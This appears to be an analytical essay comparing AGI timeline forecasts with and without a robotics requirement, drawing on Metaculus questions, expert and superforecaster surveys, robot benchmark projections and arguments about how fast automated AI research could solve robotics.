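| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Get 90% on sentences that test what a pronoun refers to, and beat three quarters of students at SAT mathematics from images of the pages | Get at least 75% in every subject of the MMLU exam and 90% on average |
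| Other mental skills | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge | Solve 90% of the APPS programming problems at the first attempt |
| Physical skill | None | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent |

The Decoder says the version without a robot covers what a typical college graduate can easily do. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, lists the four criteria of the harder version. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the harder version's wording for another forecasting site.

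The model car is an odd choice for anyone who favours household tests, because the robot gets instructions and doesn't have to work in an unfamiliar home. It also needn't be reliable, since one successful demonstration is enough. The task does require precision, which was a weak point of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, when it fitted a puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20 attempts.

On 30 October 2025, the median forecast was 17 October 2027 for the question without the robot requirement and June 2033 for the question with it, a gap of more than five and a half years. By early December 2026, the median for the robot question had moved earlier, to 15 April 2030. Comparing this date with the 2025 forecast for the other question would not reliably show the current gap, because that forecast may also have changed.

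Even the gap on a single day can't be put down to the robot alone, since the harder question also has a tougher conversation test and different exams. It resolves only when a system meets the last of its criteria:

*T* = max(*T*_talk, *T*_exams, *T*_code, *T*_robot)

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to meet the model car criterion in 2030 and every other criterion by 2028. Dropping the model car criterion would then bring her AGI forecast forward by two years. If she instead expects AI not to pass the conversation test until 2031, dropping the model car criterion would not change her forecast.

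If each of the four criteria had an independent 84 per cent chance of being met by a certain date, the chance of all four being met would be about 50 per cent (0.84⁴). Removing the robot criterion would raise it only to about 59 per cent (0.84³).

The forecasts have also shifted so much that it is hard to see a steady judgement about robots in them. The median forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was 4 April 2030 in February 2025 and almost the same in December 2026. In between, it slipped to June 2033, and in March 2026 it stood at September 2032, according to Longterm Wiki. The forecast for the question without a robot has swung even more. The Decoder reported that it moved from October 2042 to January 2026 within about a year. Each question yields one date for all its criteria together, so nobody can tell which criteria the forecasters reconsidered.

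People will probably also dispute what counts as one system. Matuschak, in notes on whether AGI has already arrived, quotes the rule that the system must be able to report its progress and identify objects while assembling the model car, and must not be "cobbled together" from parts that each specialise in one task. A language model that delegates the assembly to a separately trained robot model might therefore fail, even if the pair built the car perfectly. Asking the same people to forecast separately when each criterion will be met would isolate the effect of the robot requirement far better than comparing the two questions.

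### Forecasts that leave the body out

Many forecasters drop the requirement for physical ability. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, treat robots as a separate forecasting problem. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) based its definition of AGI on a Metaculus question but kept only a Turing test, against a strong human opponent who may consult experts. To compare several well-known forecasters, FutureSearch used a single definition, the automation of "most purely cognitive labor", but admitted that this was a stretch for some of them.

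The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that used a more exact milestone. The AI must be commercially available and must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It may cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert's date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, gave 2047.

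Those dates assume that the milestone arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely. Without that assumption, the date by which AGI is as likely as not comes later:

0.8 × P(by that year, if this century) = 0.5

P = 0.625

This figure is halfway between the experts' 50 per cent for 2050 and their 75 per cent for 2065, which roughly corresponds to the late 2050s. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate answers. The survey also asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and that could happen well after somebody builds it.

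In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November post from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a very different event, the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher. They place this roughly at the point when an AI company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them think this will probably happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7.

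Extrapolating different measures of progress gave them dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their fuller model, which also allows for AI speeding up its own development, gave a median of February 2027 when fitted to the 1.7 figure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent.

An AI could replace AI researchers without being good at law or nursing, so this is a narrower milestone than the institute's. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will reach a broader milestone before 2028. They describe it in one place as AI that can automate all white-collar work, and in another as AI that beats top experts at "virtually all tasks". The second description could be read to include physical work, such as fixing a roof.

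The white-collar milestone resembles the institute's definition of AGI, and neither requires a body, but their forecasts are about 22 years apart. That is almost four times the gap between the Metaculus forecasts in October 2025. A forecast can depend far more on who makes it and when than on whether the definition includes a robot.

The institute's panel answered before the autumn's new models and METR's report came out, and its short-term forecasts already looked too slow. The median expert expected the best model to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still running, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated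 it the most, experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to expect cognitive milestones before 2050, but it is little evidence of whether the same people also underestimate progress in robotics.

### The same forecasters on household robots

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes three scenarios for 2030. With slow progress, robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. With moderate progress, they do the dishes as quickly as people, and with rapid progress, they can help in any home or factory in the world. A system counts as having an ability only if it is as cheap and reliable as a human. Economists on average put the chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61.4 per cent.

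Respondents had to choose the scenario that fitted best overall, across research, problem-solving, creativity, independent action and robotics, so the 61.4 per cent is not the probability that robots will wash dishes at human speed. Someone who expected brilliant software and clumsy robots could reasonably have chosen the moderate scenario. The survey also had no option below slow progress, so a person who expected no useful household robots still had to pick a scenario that contained them.

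The blogger titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that an earlier survey by the institute asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, but the report presented the answers as the probability of each scenario. The institute corrected the report, but respondents may have misread the question in the same way.

A commenter on that post thought even the slow scenario was far too optimistic, and put the chance of AI reaching its general level by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand. In that scenario, robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, but they are slower than people and need a consistent environment and occasional guidance. Figure's results in thirty unfamiliar homes make it hard to defend such confidence that robots will fall short.

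The same comment mentions a Metaculus median of mid-2032 for a reliable, general household robot. That is within about a year of the June 2033 median for general AI that can assemble a model car, which is some evidence that forecasters expected physical skill to be among the last criteria met. However, a reliable household robot is much harder to achieve than the assembly of one model car.

Forecasters are more optimistic about a cheaper, less precisely defined robot. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 74 per cent chance that a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video and costs less than $20,000 will be commercially available before 2030. A robot could meet that description and still often fail at everyday tasks such as handling plates.

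### One in ten, a quarter or nine in ten

Playground projects robot skill from test results rather than from people's opinions. In November 2026, the best language model completed one in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks. If the pace of improvement since September continues for a year, Playground projects that this share will rise to about nine in ten. At the pace of the last two years, it would rise to about one in four.

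The two projections are further apart than the percentages suggest. Success in one attempt out of ten means odds of 1 to 9:

- A quarter means odds of 1 to 3, which are three times as good.
- Nine in ten means odds of 9 to 1, which are 81 times as good.

The faster projection therefore requires the odds of success to double about every eight weeks for a year, and the slower one about every seven and a half months.

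The fast pace comes mostly from two releases. The leading model's odds of outscoring π0, Playground's reference point from 2024, grew 2.4 times in the year to August 2026 and more than nine times in the next three months. But Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra added 281 rating points within eight days in November, which multiplied the odds by:

10^(281/400) ≈ 5

On a logarithmic scale, a fivefold rise is about three quarters as large as a ninefold one. Until then, the leading models of the autumn, starting with GPT-6 Astra, were all at around 20 to 1. A trend line from Astra's release to the beginning of November would have been almost flat. Two weeks later, Playground's trend line showed a doubling every five weeks.

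Other measures confirm the jump. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 25 to 43 per cent in three months. The earlier rise from 17 to 25 per cent took a year. On precision tasks, the leader's odds of success rose 21-fold after a year with no measurable progress. Three months is too short a period to tell whether such jumps will continue. If they came from a first round of training on robot data, as Playground suspects, the easiest gains may already be over. Models built specifically for robots have stayed on the slower trend.

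The faster projection also doesn't assume that models will become quicker or cheaper. The time per completed task falls from about 30 minutes to 3, and the cost from $115 to about $12, only because the robot wastes fewer attempts. The robot would still use about $230 of computing an hour, as it does now, which is far more than a household would pay somebody to clear the table. It would also be doing a known set of tasks, so the projection doesn't cover unexpected requests, such as a stranger asking for coffee.

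### Would automated researchers solve robotics?

The case for a short lag starts from the AI Futures Project's forecast. If AI can replace the best AI researchers, companies can use it to build better AI, including better robot controllers. Such AI could design simulators, write reward functions, choose experiments and find ways to learn from less data. Thousands of copies could work on robotics at once. On this view, the physical requirement makes little difference to the forecast, because AI that matches people at desk work will soon work out how to match them at everyday physical tasks.

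How soon depends on how much of the work has to happen in the physical world. If *f* is the share of a robotics project's time that nobody can speed up, such as waiting for a real arm to finish a trial, and AI makes the rest *s* times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / [*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*]

If physical trials take half of a project's time and the rest becomes ten times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. If simulation cut the physical share, *f*, to a tenth, the project would go 5.3 times as fast. People who expect a short lag are in effect assuming that *f* is small. The 2026 results give them some support, since general-purpose models improved quickly without the months of demonstrations that earlier robot models needed. However, the companies have not said how much robot data they used.

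The opposing case rests on data, reliability and hardware. Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) stresses that progress in robotics depends on high-quality training data, and the internet contains far less robotics data than text. A model can read many descriptions of wet cups without learning how one slips. Figure's phone recordings may ease this shortage, but they don't include data on the forces on a robot's fingers.

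Brooks argues that getting a technology to work at scale is much harder than getting it to work once, and that technologies such as domestic electricity took more than fifty years of continuous large-scale use to reshape the economy. Denain and Rivière add that manufacturers have to build every robot, whereas software can be copied. Even if a humanoid could do most manual work tomorrow, the capacity of factories and suppliers would limit how many people it could replace.

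These two points are about impact more than ability. A shortage of robots would delay the day when robots do most physical work, but it would not delay AGI under a definition that includes physical skill, because one robot is enough to build the model car or make the coffee. Mowshowitz similarly distinguishes between when a system has a capability and when it affects the physical world. Poor robot hands do limit ability, because a robot that can't grip a shirt can't do the laundry, however well its model reasons.

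Professional forecasters disagree even about how robots will affect jobs in the near term. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, one forecaster calls humanoid robots experimental, with immature perception and dexterity, and another notes that eliminating seven million jobs would take many robots. A third expects real effects soon because humanoid companies are targeting this work.

The most useful evidence for deciding between the two cases would come from testing robots in unfamiliar homes on tasks that aren't disclosed in advance. Their results could then be compared with those of people operating the same robots by remote control.

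| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| AI takes over most AI research, and within a year or two robots do the jobs about as well as the human operators | A short lag |
| AI takes over the research, but robots still fail at jobs that the operators complete | A long lag caused by data or by the models |
| The operators fail at the same jobs | A long lag caused by hardware |
| Robots pass the test but need frequent help during months of ordinary use | Brooks's argument about reliability |
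| Robots match the operators before AI takes over AI research | Little or no lag, but not because of automated research |

The argument for a short lag begins only once AI has replaced AI researchers, so a slow year for robots before then would not refute it. Playground's tasks offer an earlier check. A success rate near nine in ten in November 2027 would show that the autumn's pace had lasted, while a rate near a quarter would show that progress had slowed. Neither result would reveal the cause unless the companies also disclosed how much new robot data they had bought and how much of the research their models had done.
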